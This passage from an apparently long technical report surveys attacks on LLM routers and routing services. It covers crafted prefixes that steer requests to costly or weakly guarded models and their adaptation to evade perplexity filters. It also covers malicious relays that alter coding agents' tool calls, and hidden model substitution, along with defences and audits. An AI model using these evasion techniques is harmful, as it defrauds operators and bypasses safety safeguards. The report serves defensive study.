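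An attack can make a customer unprofitable without moving every request. With the invented prices, moving 57% of the weak-model requests to the strong model raises the average cost of the customer's requests from $0.011 to about $0.016, more than the $0.014 the customer pays. Any rate above a third would cause a loss.

All four routers learned from the same data, which probably made transfer easier. These results are therefore weak evidence about a company's private router.

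### Why these inputs work

Routers of this kind give high scores to text that resembles questions on which the strong model did better in training. They don't measure how hard a question is by solving it. This fits the finding in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* that open routers sent even easy code and arithmetic to the strong model. A crafted prefix exploits the same weakness and doesn't need to contain meaningful words.

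Zhang and colleagues examined how the fine-tuned Llama 3 router represented such requests. They took 1,129 questions that always scored below the threshold and 1,156 that always scored above it, and recorded the numbers the router calculated for each just before scoring it, with and without a prefix. On a two-dimensional plot, the questions with prefixes formed a tight group, well away from the ordinary simple questions and closer to the hard ones. The plot covers one router and reduces thousands of numbers to two, so it gives only a rough picture, but it is consistent with the change in scores.

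The Llama 3 router had 8 billion parameters, the same as the strong model in Shafran and colleagues' main tests, so its size does not explain the weakness. The strong model usually treated the prefix as noise and answered the question, while the router gave the noise a high score. A likely reason is that the router's training data consisted of ordinary questions, with no examples that taught it to disregard meaningless text.

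Similarity-weighted ranking is also vulnerable because its scores fall in a narrow range. When scores are packed closely around the threshold, almost any disturbance can change the route. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, the prefixes raised this router's average score by only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 90% of the weak-model questions crossed the threshold. With matrix factorization, the average score rose by 0.87. Shafran and colleagues found that unoptimised random strings moved 97% of the weak-model questions on MT-Bench with similarity-weighted ranking, but only 6% on MMLU with matrix factorization.

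An attack on a cascade would instead use an input that makes the weak model's answer look doubtful. The cascade would then escalate to the strong model, and the operator would pay for both, a total of $0.022 at the invented prices.

#### Telling the router that a question is hard

Shafran and colleagues also tried four plain instructions to treat the question as complex, two they wrote themselves and two written by chatbots. With the matrix factorization router, none of the four moved any questions to the strong model on any benchmark. On GSM8K, all four sent the weak model every question that would otherwise have gone to the strong model.

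An instruction can change what a chatbot writes because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. These routers only produce a score, so a sentence saying that a question is complex is just more text to score. The added sentence may make a mathematics problem look more like casual chat. Zhang and colleagues' median scores for this router were lower for open-ended questions than for mathematics, which would explain why the instructions backfired.

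The exceptions support this explanation. One chatbot's wording moved at least 98% of the weak-model questions on all three benchmarks when the router was the BERT classifier. The other chatbot's wording made much the same request but moved none on MMLU or GSM8K. The effect apparently depended on the particular words rather than the request they expressed.

Plain instructions work on a router designed to respond to them. OpenAI listed a user's explicit request for more thought among the signals for GPT-5's router. Whether such a request counts as an attack depends on the operator's policy. An operator that invites these requests has little basis for objecting to them, but one that sells a fixed allowance of the strong model might object.

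### Raising costs is easier than lowering quality

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with different aims on the same four routers. They tested Shafran and colleagues' attack, which uses the router's scores, and two attacks from Lin and colleagues, one with full access to the router and one with none. GPT-4o was the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B the weak one, and the thresholds split each set of questions evenly between them.

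The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions that moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

| Router | To strong model, using scores | To strong model, no access | To weak model, using scores | To weak model, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 90 | 79 | 71 | 18 |
| Matrix factorization | 99 | 63 | 95 | 77 |
| BERT classifier | 99 | 90 | 74 | 39 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 86 | 41 | 10 | 30 |

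The figures for attackers with no access are probably too high. That attack uses stand-in routers to pick out questions that score highly, and Zhang and colleagues used the four target routers as the stand-ins. An attacker who knew nothing about the target would have to use other routers.

More access to the router did not always make an attack more effective. On GSM8K, the attack with full access to the Llama 3 router moved 69% of the weak-model questions, compared with 86% for the attack that used only scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the full-access attack having been prepared on open-ended questions, which are unlike GSM8K's school mathematics.

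Moving questions to the weak model was harder, with success rates below 60% in most cases. With the Llama 3 router, the score-based prefixes backfired, reducing the weak model's share of questions from 50% to 32.5% on MMLU and to 42.9% on MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare words and odd text make any question look more complex, which helps an attacker who wants the strong model but hinders one who wants the weak model. Shafran and colleagues had seen the same effect when they tried to push MMLU questions to the weak model on this router. In their test, 55% of the weak-model questions moved to the strong model, and only 5% of the strong-model questions moved to the weak one.

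On MMLU, the matrix factorization router was the hardest of the four to push towards the strong model, with success rates below 70%. It was also the easiest to push towards the weak model, with rates above 54% for every attack and benchmark. An operator who tested only for attacks that raise costs might therefore choose the router most vulnerable to attacks that lower quality.

The score-based attack lowered the matrix factorization system's GSM8K score from 38% to 15%, close to the weak model's own 14%. The operator's bill would also have fallen, so the operator would have seen no sign of a problem in its accounts. Zhang and colleagues also found that crafted inputs could send more harmful requests to a less guarded model, although success varied widely between routers.

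### Commercial routers

In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried their prefixes on commercial routers, using the 72 MT-Bench questions. They reused the 40 prefixes they had made for the open routers, without tuning them for the commercial ones.

Unify's router was the most consistently vulnerable. It normally sent 49% of the questions to GPT-4o, and the prefixes moved 79% to 91% of the rest, depending on which open router they came from. The cost of answering all 72 questions rose from $0.13 to about $0.22.

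Not Diamond's router resisted the prefixes better. Without them, it sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o, and the prefixes moved 15% to 21% of the rest, or two or three questions. With OpenAI's o1-mini as the strong model, the router split the questions more evenly, but the prefixes still moved only 13% to 16% of the weak-model questions to the strong model and moved a few others from the strong model to the weak one.

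OpenRouter's router normally sent 96% of the questions to Llama 3 70B. Nine of the 40 prefixes moved all of these questions to GPT-4o, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25, and the other 31 had no effect. The researchers could not explain the difference. However, an attacker needs only one working prefix and can identify it by checking the name of the model that answers.

#### Later tests on OpenRouter and GPT-5

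Tang and colleagues tested OpenRouter again when its strong models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. They observed the router's choices on only 120 requests, which cost $0.98, then tuned a short string to the router and added it to the end of each question. The table shows the share of questions that went to a strong model.

| Questions | Without the string | With the string |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 12% | 89% |
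| GSM8K | 37% | 88% |
| MT-Bench | 32% | 79% |
| RouterArena (mixed tasks for testing routers) | 25% | 93% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0% | 31% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 57% | 61% |
| Average | 27% | 74% |

The baselines for the first three sets are unreliable. On GSM8K, the 37% baseline has a standard deviation of 53 points over three runs, which is possible only if the router sent almost every question to a strong model in one run and very few in the others. The RouterArena result is better evidence, because its baseline was stable and the researchers had not used RouterArena questions to prepare the string.

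The average price per token rose by a factor of 2.7 on MMLU and 2.9 on RouterArena. The average answer on RouterArena also grew from 356 to 740 tokens, so the cost of an answer may have risen about sixfold. On SimpleQA, answers became half as long, which would have offset some of the increase.

Older attacks had much less effect on OpenRouter. Shafran and colleagues' prefixes and both of Lin and colleagues' attacks raised the strong models' average share from 27% to between 42% and 44%, about the same as an ordinary request to reason step by step. Among open routers, Shafran and colleagues' attack had no effect on average on GraphRouter and lowered the strong models' share on P2L from 67% to 59%. Tang and colleagues' attack raised P2L's share only to 74%, no more than the step-by-step request did. An attack that works on one router can therefore fail on another, but observing 120 routing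 choices may be enough to adapt it.

The evidence on GPT-5's router is indirect, because ChatGPT did not show which model had answered. Tang and colleagues asked 50 questions in Auto mode, with and without a string they had tuned on OpenRouter. A language-model judge rated the answers to the questions with the string better 64% of the time. With 50 questions, that is only just distinguishable from an even split.

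They also trained a classifier to recognise the style of GPT-5's Thinking mode. Its average score was 0.23 for Instant answers and 0.87 for Thinking answers. In Auto mode, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.69 when they added the string. If the Auto answers were a simple mixture of the two styles, the share from Thinking would have risen from about 28% to 72%. But the string itself might have changed the style of the answers. They tested the string on a fixed GPT-4 model and found no loss of accuracy on 30 mathematics problems, but this does not rule out a change in style.

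OpenAI has since withdrawn automatic switching for most ChatGPT users, so this result mainly concerns a design that other companies might copy. There seem to be no published attacks on Cloudflare's Auto Router or the current version of Microsoft's router. Cloudflare's router scores how much is at stake in a request, so an attacker might only need to add a sentence about an invented emergency. Such a request would be much harder to distinguish from an honest one than a request containing a string of meaningless text would be.

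## Protecting the routing decision

An operator can try to detect crafted inputs, or can limit what an attacker gains by changing the route. Either defence has to be cheap because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, a check that costs about as much as a call to the strong model defeats the purpose of routing.

### Filtering unnatural text

Many of the prefixes that fool routers are meaningless strings, so an obvious defence is to filter out text that looks unnatural. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

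exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. A small, old model such as GPT-2 can calculate it cheaply. The operator measures the perplexity of trusted requests, sets a limit, and either rejects requests above the limit or sends them to the weak model.

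In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, on GSM8K questions, a limit of 55 caught 97% of the requests that carried a crafted prefix and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. They then adapted the attack. Instead of looking only for a prefix *c* with a high router score *S*(*c*), they looked for one that maximised

*S*(*c*) − 0.01 × |perplexity(*c*) − ρ|,

where ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary questions. They aimed for the average because text with unusually low perplexity also stands out. With one of the new prefixes, the limit of 55 caught nothing.

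The adapted attack moved an average of 81% of weak-model questions to the strong model across the four routers and three benchmarks, down from 94%. The lowest result was 51%. At the invented prices used earlier, an operator loses money on a customer who moves more than a third of these questions, so even the lowest result would cause a loss.

Attackers can also use ordinary language, which a filter for unnatural text is not designed to flag. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the RerouteGuard detector described below, set a perplexity limit of about 224, the highest value among their ordinary requests. This limit caught none of the prefixes written in normal sentences. On MMLU it also missed all the meaningless prefixes, probably because a short prefix has little effect on the average for a long question. They also cite a report of an attack on GPT-5 in which the ordinary phrase "Respond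 quickly" sent a harmful request to a less secure model.

Stricter filters catch more attacks but interfere with more normal inputs. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) tested three filters that trim suspicious text before it reaches a two-model cascade. The most effective, which detects an unusual number of characters per token, stopped 77% to 81% of attacks at its strictest setting but interfered with 46% of normal inputs. A filter based on hand-written patterns interfered with only 6.5% of normal inputs at its strictest setting but stopped at most 27% of attacks.

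An operator could instead have a language model rewrite each request, which would probably remove a meaningless prefix. If rewriting cost as much as a weak-model call ($0.002 at the invented prices), it would use 22% of the $0.009 that an even split saves on each request. Shafran and colleagues add that rewriting may worsen the answers, because models are sensitive to how a question is phrased.

### Watching for unusual accounts

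Shafran and colleagues also suggest looking for accounts whose requests go to the strong model unusually often. This check doesn't depend on what the crafted text looks like, but gathering evidence takes time. Suppose half of honest requests go to the strong model, independently of one another. The chance that an honest account's first 10 requests all go to the strong model is about 1 in 1,000, so about 98 of 100,000 honest accounts would look suspicious. The chance that its first 20 requests all go there is about 1 in a million.

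Real requests are not independent. Someone who uses the service only for difficult mathematics may get the strong model nearly every time, and the operator would be wrong to treat that person as an attacker. An attacker can also mount a Sybil attack, opening many accounts and sending only a few requests from each so that no account builds up a suspicious record. Requiring a payment card or proof of identity makes this harder but also deters some honest customers.

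The operator could give each account its own threshold and adjust it to keep the strong model's share constant, without having to accuse anyone. If a customer adds the same prefix to every question, all the scores rise, but so does the threshold. The customer could still use the prefix selectively, to get the strong model for the questions that matter most, but the operator would pay no more than planned. This would hurt honest customers with hard questions, because the weak model would answer half of those questions.

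Account monitoring is better suited to detecting attacks on the operator's budget than attempts to reach a model with weaker safeguards, because one harmful request barely changes an account's share. Sun and colleagues recommend monitoring cascades for abnormal patterns of escalation, which has the same limitation.

### The RerouteGuard detector

RerouteGuard is a small classifier that reads each request before the router does. Zhang and colleagues trained it to tell whether two requests are of the same kind, both normal or both attacks.

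They began with 11,557 simple questions that scored in the bottom half on all four RouteLLM routers. They made the attack examples by adding prefixes from the three attacks in their earlier tests, using 50 prefixes per attack. They then built pairs of requests containing two normal questions, two attacks, or one of each. In about half of the mixed pairs, the attack was the normal question with a prefix added, so the classifier could not rely on a difference in subject.

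Training works as follows:

1. A text encoder converts both requests into embeddings.
2. One part of the training objective, the contrastive part, moves the embeddings of two requests closer together if they are of the same kind and further apart if they are not.
3. The other part trains a final layer to say whether the pair is mixed, using the two embeddings, the differences between them and their products.

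RerouteGuard compares each new request with four known normal questions from the training data and blocks any request that it classifies as different from at least three of them. The check takes about 0.009 seconds, while the fastest of the four routers takes 0.04 seconds.

Comparing requests made a large difference. A similar classifier trained to judge each request by itself wrongly flagged more than 85% of the normal questions from MMLU and GSM8K. Prompt Guard, an existing detector of jailbreaks and injections, flagged nearly every normal request, and a majority vote among the four routers stopped almost none of the attacks.

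#### Detection rate and false alarms

RerouteGuard detected over 99% of the attacks in the main tests. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-positive rate below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. At 2.5%, a million normal requests would produce 25,000 false alarms. If the detector also caught 990 of 1,000 attacks, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

Blocking that many honest requests is hard to justify if the attacks only raise costs. At the invented prices, moving a request from the weak model to the strong one costs the operator $0.018, so stopping 990 attacks saves about $18. That is less than a tenth of a cent for each honest request blocked. Sending flagged requests to the weak model would do less harm than blocking them, since many would have gone there anyway. But if the attacker is trying to reach a weak model with poor safeguards, this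 would complete the attack, so the operator would need to send flagged requests to the better-protected model or refuse them.

False alarms may also be more common on complex questions, where routing matters most. RerouteGuard's accuracy was 96% on 11,421 questions that all four routers scored as complex. If none of those questions were attacks, the detector would wrongly block about 40,000 of every million similar questions.

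#### Attackers who know about the detector

Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about RerouteGuard. In the first test, the attacker could see the scores from both the router and the detector, and searched for a prefix that scored well on both. None of these attacks succeeded. In the second, the attacker had full access to both systems, and 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector.

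The zero in the first test is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacker tuned the prefix using the detector's score for the prefix alone, but in use RerouteGuard reads the prefix and the question together. An attacker who scored complete requests might do better. The researchers also didn't test an adapted version of the attack that uses ordinary language.

RerouteGuard's main tests used new prefixes, but they came from the same three attack methods as the training data. Akhi found that prompt-injection detectors did much worse when a whole type of attack was missing from training. RerouteGuard was trained on prefixes, but the later attack by Tang and colleagues adds its string to the end of a request. RerouteGuard also processes at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. If it cuts off the end of longer requests, as such classifiers usually do, a string placed there would never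 reach it.

### Rules that a router can only tighten

Another approach limits the consequences when the router is wrong. The operator sets a default rule, which the router can make stricter for a particular request but never looser. An attacker who controls the router's decision can cause unnecessary restrictions but cannot remove the default protections.

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on agents that face planted instructions. Their router chooses security rules instead of models. Every sensitive detail of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, has a default rule about where its value may come from. Before the agent starts, the router, a language model, reads the user's request and adjusts the rules to fit. For example, if the user asks the agent to reply to Lily, the router can name Lily as a trusted source, and the agent may then use the address from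 her authenticated email. Ordinary software checks each action against the rules without using a language model.

The router never reads the emails or web pages that might contain an attack, but it can still make mistakes. The researchers tested four models as the router on 60 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They then added a constraint that discards any change that would loosen a default rule.

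| Model used as router | Rules loosened | Rules tightened | Attack success, unconstrained | Attack success, tighten-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67 | 16 | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 9 | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 13 | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The three cheaper routers loosened rules far more often than Opus, so more attacks succeeded. With the constraint, attack success fell to zero for every router. Each result covers 560 attack cases, so the true rate could still be about 0.5%. The comparison also used a standard attack that did not adapt to the defence.

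In tests without attacks, the constraint reduced the number of tasks the agent completed with the cheaper routers from between 12 and 14 of the 60 to between 9 and 11. In the same tests, the agent completed 28 tasks with no defence, 22 with Opus as an unconstrained router, and 15 with the default rules and no router. The default rules alone also allowed no successful attacks. The differences are small, but they suggest that an operator with a cheap router might do better to remove it and keep the default rules.

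Attackers can also exploit whatever the default rules leave unrestricted. In another test, Ma and colleagues found that an attacker could get the agent to send a phishing link to a coworker the user had named, because the recipient was legitimate and no rule restricted the text of the message. Strict rules can also block legitimate work. When a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, the system refused because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered.

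Other designs for controlling agents have a similar property. In *Tether* (2026), an action is blocked if any matching rule forbids it, even if other rules permit it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) gives a proof that, under stated conditions, adding a restriction can never permit more actions or raise a cap. If a system allows only the actions that every rule permits, adding a rule can only shrink the set of allowed actions or leave it unchanged.

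### Hard limits on model choice

Fixed rules would decide which models are permitted for a request, and the router would pick one of them. An attacker could then at most make the router pick the least suitable permitted model.

These rules must not depend on text the attacker can write. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) recommends basing them on information the application controls, such as the type of account or the task that the calling software declares. It warns against giving a router both untrusted text and the authority to relax its own rules.

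Which choice is stricter also depends on the aim. For controlling spending, it is the weak model, but for safety, it is the model with better safeguards, which may be more expensive. The operator therefore needs to set separate limits for cost and safety and decide which takes priority.

#### Spending caps

A spending cap counts requests or money spent outside the router and makes the strong model unavailable once the limit is reached. With a cap of 500 strong-model requests in every 1,000, the bill at the invented prices cannot exceed $11, whatever prompts users or attackers send.

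A shared cap on strong-model requests can turn an attack that raises costs into one that lowers answer quality for other users. In the earlier example, one user sent 100 of 1,000 requests and got them all to the strong model, raising that model's total to 532. A cap of 500 would send 32 of those 532 requests to the weak model, and if the cap affected users in proportion to their strong-model requests, about 26 of the 32 would come from honest users. A separate cap for each customer prevents this and limits arbitrage, but an attacker with many accounts can get around it. Charging customers for the model that answers would remove the profit from arbitrage but would make bills less predictable.

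The operator also has to decide what happens when a permitted model is unavailable. Elbakoury and colleagues note that switching to a more expensive model during an outage changes the cost, while returning an error keeps the cost predictable but leaves the user without an answer. A hard cap has to apply during outages too, or an attacker could exceed it by overloading the cheap model.

#### Minimum standards

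The minimum safety standard for every model, described earlier, also limits what an attacker gains by finding the model with the weakest safeguards. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 250 harmful prompts, most disguised with known jailbreaks, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% and Mixtral to 76%. An attack that used the matrix factorization router's scores raised the system's rate of harmful answers from 42.8% to 73.4%. To meet a strict standard, the operator would have to drop Mixtral or add safeguards to it.

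Minimum quality standards can limit attempts to make answers worse, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that answers 99% of requests correctly but fails on the other 1%, which are all about drug interactions. They suggest setting a minimum for each group of requests and always using the strong model where the operator considers it essential.

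Such a requirement has to be a fixed rule, because a router that only adds a penalty for poor quality may still choose the cheap model. Suppose the minimum quality is 0.950. The strong model just meets it and costs $0.015, while the cheap model reaches 0.949 and costs $0.0006. With a penalty of $2 per unit of missing quality, the cheap model's total is $0.0006 + 2 × 0.001 = $0.0026, which is still below $0.015, so the router picks it.

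A fixed rule that sends medical questions to the strong model stops an attacker from pushing them to the weak one, provided that the application identifies them reliably. A pharmacy's software could label everything sent from its medicines page as medical, regardless of wording. The drawback is that simple questions from that page, such as whether a product is in stock, would also go to the strong model.

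#### Safety checks outside the router

The operator can also run the same safety classifier on every request and answer, whichever model the router picks. If it caught 95% of harmful answers from either model, the harm rates in Zhang and colleagues' test would fall from 76% to 3.8% for Mixtral and from 10.4% to 0.5% for GPT-4o. Reaching the weaker model would then raise an attacker's chance of success by about 3 percentage points instead of 66. But a jailbreak that works on the model may also get past the classifier, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

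The checks have to be independent of the route. In Liu and colleagues' router, a rule for programming questions can omit the personal-data filter, so a customer-support message worded to look like a programming question might skip it. Under a tighten-only policy, every request would go through a basic set of checks, and individual rules could only add more. Programming requests would then also go through the personal-data filter, which would slow them slightly.

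## Routing services between users and model providers

The defences above protect an operator from users who try to manipulate its router. An operator that buys access to models through a routing service also has to trust the service, which can read and change every request and answer that passes through it.

### What a routing service can read and change

To use a routing service, a developer usually just replaces the model provider's web address with the service's. The encrypted connection from the developer's software then ends at the service, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The answer comes back the same way. Encryption protects each connection from outsiders, but the service itself can read both the request and the answer. In the kitchen-appliance shop example, the service could read the customer's complaint, the order details the assistant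 looked up and any access key that ended up in the conversation.

A routing service has to read at least the name of the requested model, so its access to requests is not a sign of bad intent. But Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes how a request can pass through several services in a row. The developer typically configures only the first. If each of four services handling a request had an independent 2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one was dishonest would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

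Tampering is more dangerous with agents than with chatbots. Someone who reads an altered answer may notice the problem. An agent's tool calls are instructions that software carries out, such as running a command or installing a program. If a service alters a tool call but keeps the expected format, the agent's software has no original to compare it with. A coding agent often has the same permissions as the developer who runs it, so one altered command can compromise the developer's computer. Many agents can also run commands without asking the user first, which makes tampering particularly effective, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

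### The study of 428 services

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for such behaviour in 428 routing services. They bought access to 28 paid services on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from online shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free services from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an account of the full paper, describes how they tested each one:

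1. They opened an account with the service.
2. They connected a coding agent through it, in an isolated environment, and gave the agent programming and command-line tasks.
3. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
4. A second agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified each as harmless, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

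The researchers also planted credentials in the traffic, including access keys for Amazon's cloud and the key to a small cryptocurrency wallet. They monitored these accounts, which nobody else had a legitimate reason to use.

| Behaviour | Paid services (28) | Free services (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
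| Planted cloud key used afterwards | 0 | 17 |
| Planted wallet emptied | 0 | 1 |

These counts are too small to show that paying for a service makes it safer. One in 28 paid services is 3.6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. Eight in 400 free services is 2%, with a range of about 0.9% to 4%. None of the paid services led to misuse of a planted cloud key, but if they did so as often as the free ones (4.25%), a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

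The true numbers may be higher than the test found, because some services may have misbehaved only under conditions that the researchers never triggered. Of the two services that were found to hide their behaviour, one acted normally for the first 50 requests, and the other tampered only with certain sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A service that copied credentials without using them would also have passed the test.

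#### What the study can say about well-known services

Most of the services in the study came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The study did not sample services used by large companies or available only by invitation. It mentions OpenRouter and LiteLLM as background but did not test them, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of how likely OpenRouter is to tamper with answers. Unlike an anonymous seller, a well-known company also has customers, contracts and a reputation to lose.

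The study does show what any service in that position could technically do, and an attacker who compromises an honest service could do the same. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM that had access to every request and response on the affected systems. Help Net Security attributes the attack to a confusion between software packages, but *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* attributes it to a stolen publishing credential. Companies can run LiteLLM themselves, so avoiding third-party services does not remove the risk.

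Resellers can also route customers through poorly protected relays without telling them. Liu, Shou and colleagues set up such relays as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was already running commands without asking, so a simple alteration to the traffic could have changed what it did.

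#### Checks on the user's side

The researchers connected four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to a service they had built to alter tool calls. None of the programs checked whether a tool call matched what the model had written. At least 99.6% of the altered calls arrived in a valid format, though a permission prompt or an isolated environment might still have stopped them from doing harm.

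A user can add checks before a command runs. The strongest check tested allows downloads only from listed websites and installations only of listed packages. On artificial examples, it blocked every altered command and 1% of harmless ones, but an attacker who knew about it got past it every time. A second check, which looks for unusual tool calls, flagged 89% of simple alterations and about half of the disguised ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which would mean 67 interruptions a day for an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls.

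### When the model is not the one advertised

A service can also cheat without altering the text. In model substitution, a routing service or the company that runs the model supplies a cheaper or altered model under the name of the one the customer paid for. Substitution is hidden from the customer, whereas some developers now tell users when they switch models for safety reasons.

At the invented prices used earlier, a service that secretly uses the weak model to answer 10% of a million requests for the strong model saves 100,000 × $0.018 = $1,800. The customer would struggle to notice, because 90% of the answers come from the strong model and the weak model handles many of the other requests well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a researcher who unknowingly received answers from a weaker model might publish invalid findings.

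In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that sell access to restricted models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (one model as sold by one service). They don't count OpenRouter as a shadow API because it discloses its routing.

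Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's official service but about 37% through each of three other services. With one jailbreak, the official model's answers had a harmfulness score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other services' answers scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used one of those services would have concluded that the model was safer than it was. On another test, GPT-5-mini looked twice as harmful through one service as through the official one, although both scores were very low (0.04 and 0.02).

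#### Identifying the model from its answers

The researchers used fingerprinting to identify the model behind each endpoint. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised.

That figure includes cases that don't point to a cheaper substitute. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. The matches can also be wrong. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model of that size would be very unlikely to come so close, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is only slightly smaller, solved 3% of the same problems.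 The two endpoints more plausibly ran some other model, or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

A correct match doesn't guarantee good answers either. The Gemini endpoints that did badly on medical questions all matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money.

### Testing for substitution

Auditors can also compare samples of answers statistically. In model equality testing, one such method, the auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to the genuine model. A formula then measures how similar the two sets of answers are. For two answers, the similarity can be the share of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the sets is

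average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the genuine answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose the two averages within the sets are 0.60 and the average between them is 0.52. The distance is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.04 = 0.16. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits produce a distance of 0.16 or more, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

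Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked both methods on six endpoints they had set up, three that served the advertised model and three that always substituted another. With 600 requests per endpoint, the statistical test detected 81% of the substitutions and had a false alarm rate of 4.7%. Fingerprinting detected 95%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. These tests covered only complete substitution, which is the easiest case to detect. On the real services, the statistical test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons.

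#### Honest differences

A statistical difference does not prove fraud, because honest companies run the same model in different ways. They set different temperatures (which control how random the answers are), add their own hidden instructions, and use different hardware and software. Some also store the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantization). Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of companies offering the same model and found differences in 14, which they attribute to quantization and low-level software. Whether a heavily quantized model still counts as the advertised one depends on what the seller promised.

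An auditor can allow for these differences by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the test then misses more substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calibrated two older tests to tolerate the usual variations between honest companies. One was a version of model equality testing. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), checks where the service's answer ranks among many answers from the genuine model. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers.

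#### Looking for individual answers that stand out

The method of Mei and colleagues relies on the fact that an honest company's settings affect all its answers, while partial substitution affects only some. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how surprising it finds each token of an answer from the service, using −ln *p* as in the perplexity formula. The answer's score is

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

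An answer scores 4 if its total surprise is 260 when the model's expected total is 200, with a standard deviation of 15. The auditor finds the temperature at which scores across the batch average about zero, which removes most of the effect of the company's settings. The auditor then counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the limit was 7 in 200.

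The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they had reason to consider honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in answers from other models. The table gives the percentage of audits that detected the substitution, by share of answers replaced and number of requests.

| Advertised model and answer length | Substitute | 5% replaced, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 25%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests |
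|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 9 | 33 | 73 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | 19 | 69 | 98 | 93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B | 29 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

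A model from another family is easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model is much harder, and detection depends on who runs it. With long answers, the audit usually detected Qwen3.6 from a third-party host when it supplied 10% of the answers, but almost never detected Qwen3.6 from its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and took a few minutes on one graphics processor, so a customer could run one every day. The method still produces false alarms when a company's practices fall outside the variations used to calibrate it. For example, it flagged one endpoint whose operator openly adds its own instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

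#### Estimating how much a service replaces

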